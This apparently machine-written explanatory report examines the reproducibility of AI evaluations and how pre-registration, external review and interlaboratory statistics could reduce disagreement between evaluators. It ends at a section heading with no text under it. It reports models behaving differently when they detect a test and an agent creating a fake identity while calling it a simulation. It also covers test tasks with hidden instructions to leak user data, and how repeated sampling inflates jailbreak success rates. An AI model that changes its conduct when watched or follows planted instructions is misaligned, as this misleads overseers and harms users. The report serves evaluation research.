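# Effects of pre-registration and external review on the reproducibility of AI evaluations

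## What pre-registration, external review and reproducibility mean for AI evaluations

An AI evaluation is a structured test that measures what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards stop it from doing. Companies and governments rely on these tests when they decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Yet two competent teams can test the same model and report different results, and outsiders can seldom rerun the test behind a published safety claim. Researchers have proposed two remedies, both borrowed from older sciences. Pre-registration means filing a time-stamped plan of the questions, methods and analysis before anyone knows the results. External review means having people outside an organisation examine its evaluations or the safety claims it bases on evaluations.

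### The tests and the decisions that rest on them

Some evaluations, called benchmarks, resemble school exams, with a fixed set of questions and a score at the end. Others are closer to experiments. In red-teaming, testers try to get harmful output past a model's safeguards. An uplift study measures how much a model helps with a task by comparing people who use it with people who don't. In *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) distinguish between results that measure capability (how a model could behave in the world) and those that measure alignment (how it would behave). Capability results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into prompts, tools and computing budget, because a model that fails with a careless prompt may succeed with a better one.

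The company that trained the model, called the developer, usually runs most of the tests. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute run their own tests, sometimes jointly with institutes abroad. Independent organisations such as METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous capabilities, also run tests. Under the European Union's AI Act, the developer, the EU's AI Office and independent experts acting for that office may test the most powerful models.

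In the company policies that Paskov and colleagues describe, a model's test results determine which safeguards Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI must apply to it. Twelve leading companies published or updated safety frameworks of this kind in 2025, according to *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026), an Oxford position paper addressed to one of the main AI research conferences. Under the EU law, a bad result could plausibly lead the AI Office to demand new safeguards, pull a model from the market or impose a fine.

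### Three things called reproducibility

Scientists use the word "reproducible" loosely, as Goodman, Fanelli and Ioannidis pointed out in *What does research reproducibility mean?* (2016). They distinguished three senses of the word, which apply to AI with little adjustment.

Methods reproducibility, the narrowest kind, means that someone who runs the developer's own code and prompts on the same model gets the same number. But according to *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, identical code can give different results in a different computing environment, and a data source can change between runs. When testers access a model over the internet, the provider may also change it without changing its name.

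Results reproducibility is a stricter standard that requires a second team to rebuild the test from the published report, follow the original procedure as closely as it can, and get the same result within the stated uncertainty. Inferential reproducibility means that two teams reach the same conclusion about the risk, whether or not they used the same test.

In a hypothetical case, a developer gives a model 200 hacking exercises, with one attempt at each, and the model solves 30 of them, or 15%. The developer's policy requires extra safeguards at 40%, so the developer reports that the model falls below the threshold. An outside team runs the same code on the same saved version of the model, with the same random seed, and also gets 15%. Another team writes new code from the report and gets 17%, which is consistent with the first result because the 95% margin of error with 200 exercises is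 about five percentage points. A third team lets the model try each exercise ten times, as a patient attacker would, and the model solves 55%, so this team concludes that the model needs the extra safeguards. No team made an arithmetic error, and both reruns reproduced the developer's figure. The third team reached a different conclusion because the developer's conclusion depended on a guess about how hard an attacker would try, which was included in the code as a setting. Teams can also get very different figures and reach the same conclusion, as they would with 8% and 25%, which are both below the threshold.

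Writers on AI use "reproducibility" in different senses. Paskov and colleagues mean the first one, the same code and data under the same conditions. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, reserve the word for a different team with a different set-up, which is close to the third. Heyard, Pawel and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility*, mean agreement between a study and its repetitions, and they found 50 ways of measuring it. For safety results, the most useful default is the second sense, in which a result is reproducible if another team, given the report and the necessary access, obtains it again within the stated uncertainty. The first sense is the furthest from what a regulator wants to know, but it has one practical advantage. *Reproducible image handling and analysis* points out that it is the only kind anyone can feasibly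 check before publication.

### How much an outsider can rerun today

Vishwarupe and colleagues separate descriptive claims, such as a model's score on a benchmark, from normative ones, such as the claim that a model is safe enough to release. Decisions rest on the normative claims, which require more information to check. For example, if a company reports that outside testers found no dangerous uplift towards chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, a checker would need the test protocol, the scope of the test set, and the threshold for "dangerous" with the reasons behind it. Vishwarupe and colleagues say companies almost never publish the protocol or the reasons for the threshold. They call the general pattern an "evidential inversion" because weightier claims face stronger demands for disclosure elsewhere in machine learning, while in frontier AI safety the evaluations behind the weightiest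 claims are often the hardest to rerun. They based their ranking of claims on judgement rather than a count.

University researchers score AI companies each year in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) used 100 yes-or-no questions to score 13 companies, looking at each one's flagship model as of May 2025. The average score was 40.69 out of 100 (given as 40 in the abstract). IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

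That average is not a direct measure of reproducibility, because it covers training data, water use, sales channels and many other topics besides testing. The drop from 58 the year before also does not reliably measure the change in disclosure, because 55 of the 100 questions were new and the researchers had made several of the others stricter. The questions about testing are more relevant to reproducibility.

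| What the company tested | Companies (of 13) that published results | Companies that published code and prompts for an outside rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 12 | 2 (AI21 Labs, IBM) |
| Risks, before release | 4 | 1 (IBM) |
| Effect of safeguards added in training | 3 | 0 |

Of the 13 companies, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI released no risk evaluations that an outsider could rerun. No company adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data, so readers could not tell how much of a capability score came from memorization.

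A point in the right-hand column shows only that an outsider could attempt a rerun of the first, narrowest kind. Some companies may also have had good reason to forgo the point, since a published test for weapons knowledge could help someone build a weapon. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept this, and propose that qualified reviewers see such material in confidence and that companies narrow the claim where even that is impossible. They consider Anthropic's disclosure for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released in April 2026, the most cooperative that anyone can currently observe. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and two outside bodies published their own evaluations. But Anthropic withheld key passages of the risk assessment, and outsiders could not reproduce the safety claims.

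More openness would help, but probably less than one might hope, because reproduction often fails even in ordinary AI research, which has few dangerous materials to protect. Snelleman, Hoos and Gundersen (2026), in *The cost of reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, cite an average success rate of 50.0% for reproducing the 30 most cited AI studies and an estimate of 63.5% for machine learning studies. In their own review of 918 papers, 6.72% of the links to code did not work.

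### From drug trials to psychology

Pre-registration began as a defence against companies that hid bad results. *Registering transparency* (Fernández-González, 2023) traces the idea of a general register of medical trials to a 1977 letter by the physician Thomas Chalmers. In 1986 John Simes pooled trials of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer twice, once using published trials and once using registered ones, and got different answers. The scandal that forced action came in June 2004, when New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline for withholding unfavourable findings about its antidepressant Paxil in children, including a raised risk of suicide. In a 1998 internal memo, the company had judged it "commercially unacceptable" to admit that its trial had not shown the drug to work.

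Within months, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) published a statement, *Clinical Trial Registration*. Its 11 member journals would consider a new trial for publication only if the sponsors had registered it by the time the first patient enrolled. The entry had to give the hypothesis, the outcomes to be measured and the target number of patients, so that anyone could later compare the published paper with the plan. The main American registry now has over half a million entries.

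Psychology adopted pre-registration later, and was concerned less with unpublished trials than with what psychologists call researcher degrees of freedom: defensible choices about a test or its analysis that can change the result and often go unreported. A researcher might drop some participants, stop collecting data early, or switch to another outcome. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a group of 270 contributors, reported repeating 100 studies from three leading journals. Science in the Classroom's *Good science is reproducible science* reprints the paper with annotations. A statistically significant effect, roughly one that chance alone would produce less than one time in twenty, appeared in 97% of the original studies but 36% of the replications. If all the original effects had been real and accurately measured, about 89 replications should have succeeded, but only 35 did. Effects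 in the replications were also about half as large on average.

Each replication team had registered its plan in public and sent it to the original authors for comment, so the project used both pre-registration and external review. But the project is not evidence that either one works, because it compared studies that journals had selected for publication with replications that it reported whatever the outcome. This difference alone could account for much of the fall. The collaboration also cautioned that a failed replication does not prove the original finding false. The project persuaded many psychologists that something had to change, and registration spread. Researchers then used trials and comparisons to study whether registering a study makes its result more reliable.

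External review has a longer and more familiar history in journal peer review, which normally begins after the results are in. With a registered report, reviewers judge the plan and the journal accepts the study before the results exist. AI research has adopted little of this. NeurIPS, the conference that Vishwarupe and colleagues address, hosted pre-registration workshops in 2020 and 2021, but Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams found that AI research venues do not require pre-registration. External review of AI safety work is more common, and its depth varies widely. A reviewer may comment on a test plan, run separate tests, or read a finished report and judge whether the evidence supports its conclusion.

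### Which errors each remedy could remove

Whether pre-registration and external review would make AI evaluations more reproducible can be split into three questions: whether a registered plan stops teams from picking favourable results, whether outside review catches mistakes before the report is published, and whether either practice brings separate teams' numbers or conclusions closer together. No known experiment has randomly assigned AI evaluation teams to pre-register or to undergo review. The case for these practices rests on scattered observations from AI, better evidence from other fields, and reasoning about how they work. That reasoning can at least identify the errors they could address.

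Pre-registration addresses the choices a team makes after seeing results, and AI testing involves many of them. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) ran 2,430 versions of one experiment on anchoring, the pull that an irrelevant number exerts on a later estimate, varying the model, the instructions, the wording of the question and the treatment of outliers, among other things. The measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. A researcher could have published any of these versions, and each extra one takes seconds to run and costs pennies. Naming the version in advance removes that freedom, or at least lets readers see where the team departed from its plan. If developers had to register every safety test, a public registry would also reveal the tests they ran but never reported, which was the original purpose of registration in medicine.

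Pre-registration does not fix a bug in the scoring program or a test that measures the wrong thing. It can even commit a team to weak elicitation if the team registers a poor prompt. Two teams can also follow careful registered plans and still get different results because their plans differ. In the hacking example, one team would have registered a single attempt per exercise and the other ten. Pre-registration limits each team's own choices, but it reduces differences between teams' results only if they adopt a common plan, or if one publishes its plan in enough detail for another to copy.

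Outside reviewers can find bugs, question thresholds and object to conclusions that go beyond the evidence, but how much they find depends on what they see. Vaccaro gives the example of a researcher who tries fifteen prompts before settling on one. A reviewer who receives only the final report cannot discover the other fourteen. Review can also improve knowledge while lowering agreement, because a reviewer who runs a separate test adds a second, possibly very different, result where the public previously had only one.

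Neither pre-registration nor external review by itself reduces chance variation in a model's answers, but a team can commit in its plan to enough repetitions to average much of it out. The harder problem is that models now behave differently when they detect a test. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, cited by Vishwarupe and colleagues, reports this finding. Two teams could therefore follow the same registered plan, satisfy the same reviewers, and get the same result, even if the model behaves differently in actual use.

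## Why evaluation teams get different results from the same model

A published score depends on the model and on settings that each team largely chooses for itself. GPQA-Diamond, a popular benchmark, is about as simple as an AI evaluation gets. Every team asks the same 198 difficult science questions, each with four possible answers. Even so, teams can make different choices at nearly every step from running the model to calculating the final percentage.

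### From the model to the published number

Teams that evaluate a model under the same name may not be testing the same model. A developer saves many versions of a model, known as checkpoints, and may release a different one from the one it tested. The same checkpoint can also behave differently depending on which company hosts it. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs benchmarks independently of developers, tested several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different hosts, and every model's score varied with the host. Some hosts cut answers short because they allowed less text than they advertised. One host did not receive the reasoning-effort setting correctly, so the model performed the same at all three levels. The experiment probably overstates the usual differences, because Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong answers, which it normally avoids in its published results.

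Evaluation teams write a prompt and choose a temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's answers are. Four common programs for running the GPQA-Diamond benchmark all word the instructions differently and use three different default temperatures between them. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature on one open model, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The benchmark has only 198 questions, so chance could explain that range, and scores varied by a similar amount when Epoch AI repeated the test with the same set-up.

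A team has more choices to make when the model works as an agent, taking many steps and using tools. The team needs a scaffold, the software that gives the agent its instructions and tools and passes back the results. It also sets a limit on tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes, and builds the agent's computing environment. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, Epoch AI found that switching the scaffold alone changed GPT-5's result by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. Environments also break, as when infrastructure problems meant that OpenAI could test its models o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 tasks.

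The team then has to score the answers. For multiple-choice questions, a short program called a parser picks the answer out of the model's text. If the parser looks for "Answer: B" and the model writes "B is correct", a right answer can count as wrong. For longer or more open-ended answers, teams often use a judge model, a second language model that grades the first. Finally, when the model attempts the same task several times, the team can either report the average or count the task as solved if any attempt succeeded.

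These choices do not always lead to disagreement. Epoch AI reran GPQA-Diamond on one leading model from each of eight developers and found no statistically significant difference from the published scores. The largest gap was 2.8 percentage points. Six of the eight published scores were higher than Epoch AI's, but chance alone would often produce a split that uneven. The standard errors were 2 to 3 points, so the comparison would not have detected slightly inflated scores. GPQA-Diamond also involves short answers and no tools, which leaves teams the least room to differ in how they run it.

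### Three government institutes test Llama 3.1

In October and November 2024, the AI safety institutes of the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore tested the same open model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and compared their results. Their experts met weekly during the work. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), to which all three belonged, published the outcome. The institutes knew that some of the benchmarks would be easy for the model, but they wanted to learn about joint testing rather than about the model.

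| Institute | Maths score (GSM8K), % | Reading score (SQuAD 2.0), F1 | Prompting on the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 | Four worked examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

GSM8K consists of grade-school maths word problems. The American, British and Singaporean teams all showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples, but Singapore's first score was 6.5 points lower. The teams then shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together and traced the differences to how the code extracted the final answer from the model's text and to the token limit for its reasoning. Correcting these settings raised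 Singapore's score to 96.2% and cut the share of problems marked wrong from 10.1% to 3.8%, so more than half of the model's apparent mistakes had come from the test set-up. The British and American scores still differ by 1.6 points, slightly more than the sum of their stated margins.

SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the passage does not answer, to see whether the model invents an answer. The F1 score combines precision (how much of the model's answer was right) with recall (how much of the right answer it gave). For this test, the teams deliberately used different prompts to see how much the scores would change. The American team spent extra time tuning its prompt and scored 9.4 points higher than the British team. The gap remained because there was no bug to fix. Since no single prompting strategy was correct, the institutes found it more informative to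 report a range of scores across strategies.

After the GSM8K episode, the institutes discussed how to clarify their methods before testing, and they named pre-registration as one step that would help them reach the same conclusions. But they had closed the gap between their scores by debugging together. A registered plan with an agreed token limit would probably have removed one of the two causes. It could also have specified how the code should extract answers, but it would not have shown whether the code did so correctly. Singapore also had little reason to suspect a fault until two other teams got higher scores, because its 89.9% was believable for a good model.

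The network came closer to a common plan in its second exercise, in February 2025. Members agreed on all the prompts for a cybersecurity test before it began and used the same software. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) reported that this saved members time reconciling their interpretations afterwards. But the UK ran the main cybersecurity tests for everyone, so the exercise could not show whether agreeing in advance brings separate teams' scores closer together.

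### Agents, judges and broken environments

The third exercise moved on to agents and involved institutes and government offices from eight countries and the European Commission. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands. In the strand that Singapore led, two models acted as agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked for help with fraud. Others gave the agent a harmless job in which it could leak private information, for example because a file contained hidden instructions to send the user's data to a stranger. The tools were simulated, so the agents could do no real harm. Human annotators marked each attempt as a pass or a fail, and two judge models marked the same attempts.

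The judges often disagreed with the humans. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* gives average disagreement rates of about 23% for one judge and 28% for the other, with rates by language ranging from 15% to 41%. In one task, the judges classified a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. In other cases, an agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question. Humans failed it for going along with part of the request, while some judges passed it because it had not finished. The judges were more lenient than humans in most languages, so their errors did not simply cancel out, although both were stricter than humans in Mandarin Chinese.

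Human marks were also an imperfect standard, because annotators disagreed about whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name, and whether unblocking a website is always unsafe. When a case was unclear, some annotators chose pass or fail anyway, and others marked it "not applicable", which removed it from the comparison with the judges. Two institutes could therefore publish different safety scores from the same transcripts.

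The UK led the second strand, on hacking skills. Together with Australia and the EU's AI Office, it ran two open models, labelled E and F, on two sets of exercises, Cybench and Intercode. Each model had ten attempts at every task. The teams began from a common baseline, then changed the temperature, token limit, prompt or available tools, one at a time. Most changes made little difference. Doubling the token limit to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. When the teams removed a tool, the agents usually worked around this, for example by running Python through the command line.

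This seems to contradict the pilot, where minor settings mattered a great deal. The most likely explanation is that the effect of a setting depends on whether it stops the model from doing what it otherwise could. A token limit that cuts off an answer lowers the score, but raising the limit does not help a model that has no other approach to try. Both models solved only around a tenth of the tasks in the harder exercises, and UK AISI cautions that a tight limit could matter more for capable models. The study also measured the effect of settings within a joint project, not how far independent teams would have diverged.

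Chance affected results more than most of the settings did. Model E solved 49% of the Intercode tasks on some attempts but not others, and Model F did so for 57%. Two teams with identical set-ups could therefore get noticeably different scores if they ran each task only once. Uncertainty about the success rate shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

The environments had faults too. Seah and colleagues searched the Intercode transcripts for phrases such as "service unavailable" and found signs of a problem in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. A keyword match does not prove that the fault caused the failure, and the agents could still have solved these tasks another way. In some cases, though, the cause was clear. The instructions for one task named a file "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Mistakes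 can also occur in reporting. Seah and colleagues found that a higher temperature hurt Model E and left Model F unaffected, but UK AISI's online summary swaps the two models.

### When attack success rates cannot be compared

A judge model's errors can make one model look safer than another when the two are equally safe. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, work this out for the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that testers manage to get a model to fulfil. Suppose the true rate is α. The judge correctly recognises a share T of the real successes and wrongly flags a share F of the failures. The rate that the team should expect to measure is

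Tα + F(1 − α).

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks on two models actually succeed half the time, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of the answers from each. With the first model, the judge catches 76% of the successes and wrongly flags 16% of the failures, so the measured success rate is 46%. With the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. A reader would conclude that the first model is safer, and checking the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the error. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that teams report the judge's performance separately for each model they test, which researchers rarely do.

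The number of attempts can distort a comparison even more. Chouldechova and colleagues examined an earlier study in which the researchers' own attack method succeeded 89% of the time and a rival method 31%. The researchers had generated one response per harmful request for the rival method, but 392 for their own, from which they judged only the one that looked most harmful. If each response has a probability p of being harmful, the probability of at least one harmful response in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is 98% when p is 1% and k is 392. Both figures were called "attack success rate", although only the 89% figure allowed for repeated attempts.

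To test the effect of repetition alone, Chouldechova and colleagues sent undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open model, 50 times each at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one response was judged harmful. The best of 17 sophisticated attacks in an earlier comparison had reached 88% on the same model, although with a somewhat different judge. Much of an attack's apparent effectiveness may therefore come from the number of tries.

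Some of the test requests were also flawed. One set of 160 requests labeled as forbidden included a question about how adult content creators manage their online presence, which a model can answer without breaking any reasonable rule. Of ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in only one case. A model gets a worse safety score for answering such requests, even when the answer is helpful and breaks no rule.

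Chouldechova and colleagues chose examples from well-known studies to support an argument, so they did not estimate how often published comparisons fail in these ways. They found that papers frequently leave the definition of success unclear and that the accompanying code often omits the calculation of the success rate. Unless a team has kept detailed records of each attempt, nobody can later recalculate the rate on a common basis.

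### Two public disputes

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions written by Epoch AI. *OpenAI’s o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Epoch AI got about 10% when it tested the released model the following April. The two scores came from different models, because OpenAI had tested a larger version before the release. Epoch AI used 290 problems, whereas OpenAI may have used an earlier set of 180. OpenAI may also have used a more powerful scaffold or given the model more computing time.

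OpenAI's published December results included a lower bound that matched Epoch AI's score, BusinessGhana reported, but readers could not tell why OpenAI's higher figure differed from it. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, wrote that even Epoch AI did not know what the higher scores meant, and suggested that OpenAI might have used extreme computing power, extra tools or a majority vote among many answers. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had also commissioned 300 of the questions and had access to the solutions for all but 50, so outsiders could not rule out that this access had helped.

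The dispute over o3 has ended, and Epoch AI publishes its prompt, token limits and answer format for FrontierMath. But *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a new version, released in June 2026, addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Faulty questions probably do not explain the gap between the two teams' o3 scores, because they would have lowered both. However, they mean that two teams could have agreed on a score and both been wrong about the model's ability.

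The second dispute concerned ordinary voters. Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good put common voter questions to seven chatbots and search tools. Its founder, Gardner, reported in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) that 13.9% of the October answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate. Anthropic's Claude gave wrong or outdated answers one time in three, and OpenAI's ChatGPT one time in ten.

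NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson's objection that the researchers had run part of the test through the developer interface, which lets programmers send questions to the model without using the consumer app. The spokesperson said some of Claude's key safeguards may not have been active there. The nonprofit that ran the test replied that it had compared the two routes in an internal study and found similar results.

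The objection is plausible. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) had described several protections that belong to the app, including standing instructions on political neutrality and a banner that sends people to a voting information service. Claude also relies on web search for recent facts, and a programmer has to enable search separately. The date of each question may also matter. According to Financial Express' *Claude will answer 'Where do I vote?' and deliver election results* (2026), Anthropic announced in mid-October that Claude would start using official voting data later that month. The nonprofit's comparison is the only direct evidence on whether the interface mattered, and it favours the nonprofit. To check it, an outsider would need to know the route and date of each answer and whether search was on. Gardner promised the full methodology for the final report,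 after the election.

In a test from the same weeks, Forum AI, a company that evaluates models, found at least one factual error in almost 40% of chatbot answers about the election, according to AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny*. That is nearly eight times the nonprofit's figure, which was a clear factual error in 5.1% of all its answers. The two teams tested different sets of models with different questions, and counting only "clear" errors may be a stricter standard than counting any error. Infobae's *Casi el 40% de las respuestas de chatbots sobre las elecciones* (2026) pointed out that AFP gave neither the number of questions nor the scoring method, so readers of the news coverage could not work out why the figures differed.

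### Models that recognise the test

Two teams can also get different results because one team's test is more obviously artificial. In the third joint exercise, a user asked an agent to invent an identity and apply for a social security number with it. The agent complied, described its actions as a simulation, and advised using such simulations responsibly. Seah and colleagues counted at least two English-language cases for Model A and at least five for Model B in which the agent seemed to realise that its surroundings were artificial. These made up about 2% of the English attempts, but the count includes only cases where the agent stated its suspicion.

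Crude tools were partly responsible. One simulated search tool for GitHub, the code-sharing site, did not accept the search commands that work on the real site, so those commands failed when agents tried them. A fault like this can lower a score directly and also reveal to the agent that it is being tested. But Seah and colleagues noticed that some agents recognised the simulation without any such clue from the tools.

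Recognizing a test can raise or lower a model's safety score. An agent that believes nothing is real may carry out a harmful task that it would otherwise refuse, as the one with the invented identity may have done. Another may behave better because it suspects that someone is watching. A team with realistic tools and a team with toy tools could therefore get different results from the same model and tasks, even if neither made a mistake in its code or scoring. The joint exercise did not compare realistic and unrealistic versions of the same tasks, so the size of the effect is unknown.

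### Which causes a plan or a reviewer could reach

Disagreements have four kinds of cause: mistakes, undisclosed choices, legitimate differences of purpose, and models that behave differently when they detect a test. One dispute can involve several, and no known study has measured how much each contributes.

Mistakes include Singapore's parsing problem, the misnamed file and the answers that hosts cut short. A written plan can commit the team to reading a sample of failed attempts before publishing a score, though it cannot fix a bug. A reviewer would need the code and the transcripts, since someone who saw only Singapore's first figure would have had no reason to object.

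A pre-registered plan works much better against undisclosed choices. If a team has to write down the number of attempts, the judge model, the interface and the rule for counting a success, readers can see that a score from 392 attempts is not comparable to a score from one. A reviewer can ask for the same details afterwards, if the team kept records. Neither remedy works when the evaluator does not know the details, for example because a developer has supplied a different version of the model without saying so.

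Some differences in results are worth keeping because teams test models for different purposes. A team that wants to know what a determined attacker could achieve should tune its prompts and allow many attempts, while a team that wants to rank twenty models should test them all the same way. If both had to follow one plan, at least one would run a test that didn't fit its purpose. A plan can state the purpose of the test, and a reviewer can object when someone uses the score for another purpose, such as treating answers from a developer interface as proof of what voters see in an app.

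Test recognition, where a model detects that it is being evaluated, is the hardest cause of differing results to address through pre-registration and external review, because two teams that share a plan will probably build equally recognisable tests. A plan can require realistic tools, and a reviewer who reads the transcripts can find agents that mention a simulation, but neither step would catch a model that recognises the test without mentioning it.

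## How disagreement between evaluators is measured

On the reading test in the 2024 pilot, three government institutes got scores of 73.3, 77.5 and 82.7 from the same model. The two that stated a margin of error put it below half a point. These margins describe how much one team's score might vary. They don't measure how much scores might differ between teams, which is what pre-registration or outside review would have to reduce. Laboratory scientists developed ways to measure this difference long ago, because two chemists rarely find exactly the same amount of a substance in the same sample.

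### A model from laboratory testing

The usual method comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), in a standard known as ISO 5725. ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023) treats a result as the sum of three terms:

y = m + B + e.

Here y is the score that a team reports and m is the average that all teams would get. B is the team effect, which is how far this team's results tend to lie above or below m. The last term, e, is the repeat error, which changes each time the team reruns its own test with the same people, equipment and procedure. If team effects and repeat errors are independent, their variances add up:

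V = τ² + σ².

V is the variance among single results from different teams. Between-team variation, τ, is the standard deviation of the team effects, and σ is the standard deviation one team gets by repeating its own test.

In the simplest version of the model, m is the true value. ISO instead measures each team effect from the overall average, because all the teams may share an error, such as the one caused by faulty questions in FrontierMath. A shared error shifts m but doesn't change τ, so a small τ shows only that the teams agree.

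To estimate the two parts, each team has to run the test more than once. *Results of an interlaboratory method performance study for the size determination*, a study of silver particles in chicken meat, shows the usual calculation. The variance within laboratories gives σ², and the variance between laboratory averages, corrected for the repeat error left in them, gives τ². *Learning from microarray interlaboratory studies* (Duewer, Jones and colleagues, 2009) analysed three rounds of a test in which 13 to 16 participants measured gene activity in the same two samples, three times each. For the stronger signals, repeat measurements by one participant typically varied by about 10%, while measurements by different participants over several months varied by about 30%. One laboratory's repeats would therefore have understated the spread by a factor of about three.

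### The spread among three institutes

The pilot's scores can go straight into this model. The table lists them in the order Singapore, UK, US.

| Test | Scores, % | Standard deviation, points | Standard deviation, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths), first results | 89.9, 94.8, 96.4 | 3.4 | 0.56 |
| GSM8K, after debugging | 96.2, 94.8, 96.4 | 0.9 | 0.21 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading) | 77.5, 73.3, 82.7 | 4.7 | 0.28 |

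These standard deviations estimate the square root of V, so they still contain some repeat error. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes did not define the plus-or-minus figures next to the British and American scores, but they are almost certainly single standard errors, so a 95% margin would be about twice as wide. When a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). For GSM8K's test set of 1,319 questions, this formula gives 0.61 points for the British score and 0.51 for the American one, which round to the published figures of 0.6 and 0.5.

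A standard error of this kind estimates how much the score would change if the team drew a new set of similar questions. But all three institutes asked the same questions, so an unusually easy set would have raised all three scores together without widening the spread between them. The published standard errors therefore overstate the repeat error. Subtracting them in full from the corrected GSM8K results leaves a τ of about 0.7 points, and subtracting nothing leaves 0.9, so the best estimate is between the two. The choice hardly matters on the reading test, because the published errors account for less than 1% of the variance.

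Laboratories often convert the spread into a limit of about 2.8 standard deviations. Two single results from different teams should differ by no more than this limit 95% of the time. The limit is 2.4 points for the corrected maths scores and 13 for the reading scores. A reader who took the British institute's 0.6 as the whole uncertainty would expect another team's maths score to fall within 1.7 points of the institute's. Whether a result counts as reproducible "within the stated uncertainty" therefore depends on whether that uncertainty includes the team effect. In published AI results, it rarely does.

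Three teams are too few to estimate the standard deviation between teams precisely. If team effects follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for a standard deviation from three results runs from about half to six times the estimate, so the intervals for 3.4 and 0.9 overlap. Singapore's corrected figure also depends on the other teams' results, because Singapore looked for a fault after seeing two higher scores. Repairing a known fault reduced the standard deviation from 3.4 to 0.9, and this reduction is a poor guide to how much joint debugging would help other teams.

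The last column of the table shows a different pattern because scores near 100% have little room to spread, so a gap of a few points there can represent a large difference in errors. Singapore's first GSM8K run marked 10.1% of answers wrong and the American run 3.6%, a ratio of about 2.8. On the reading test, the largest ratio between two teams' shortfalls from 100% was about 1.5. Statisticians allow for this with log-odds, the logarithm of the share right divided by the share wrong. On that scale, the first maths results differed twice as much as the reading results, although they differed less in percentage points. A study of whether a remedy reduces disagreement could reach opposite conclusions on the two scales, so its plan should name the scale in advance.

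### Comparing two teams on the same questions

After the debugging, the British and American maths scores still differed by 1.6 points. Combining the two standard errors as if the teams had asked different questions gives an error of 0.8 points for the difference, so the gap is barely larger than chance would explain. A paired comparison uses more of the information. It subtracts one team's mark from the other's on each question, which gives 0 where the teams agree and 1 or −1 where they differ. The average of these differences is the gap between the teams, and their spread gives the standard error of that gap.

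The scores imply that the British run missed about 69 questions and the American run about 48. If the 48 were all among the 69, the teams' results differed on only 21 questions, all of which the American run got right. The standard error of the gap would then be 0.35 points, and the gap would be very unlikely to be due to chance. If the misses overlapped only as much as expected by chance, the results differed on about 112 questions and the standard error would stay at 0.8 points. The published averages fit both cases, so distinguishing them requires the marks for each question. The teams could also use those marks to decide which transcripts to read first.

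Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends using paired differences to compare two models, and the same arithmetic works for two teams testing one model. But ten teams make 45 pairs, and at the usual 5% significance level about two of those would look different by chance alone. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) fits all the results in one statistical model that accounts for shared questions, then corrects for the number of comparisons. The paper tests this method on six open models and 1,497 shared questions, but the same mathematics would apply to comparing teams.

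Shared questions cause another problem when they come in groups. SQuAD 2.0 asks several questions about each passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. The usual formula counts these as separate evidence and so underestimates the error. Clustering corrects this by adding up the differences within each group first, then calculating the error from the group totals. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software package for evaluation statistics, cites Miller for cases where the clustered error is more than three times the usual one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a later finding, by Messing, that typical evaluation software reports errors 40 to 60% too small. If teams understate their own errors, ordinary noise will look like disagreement between them.

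### Why "no significant difference" is not agreement

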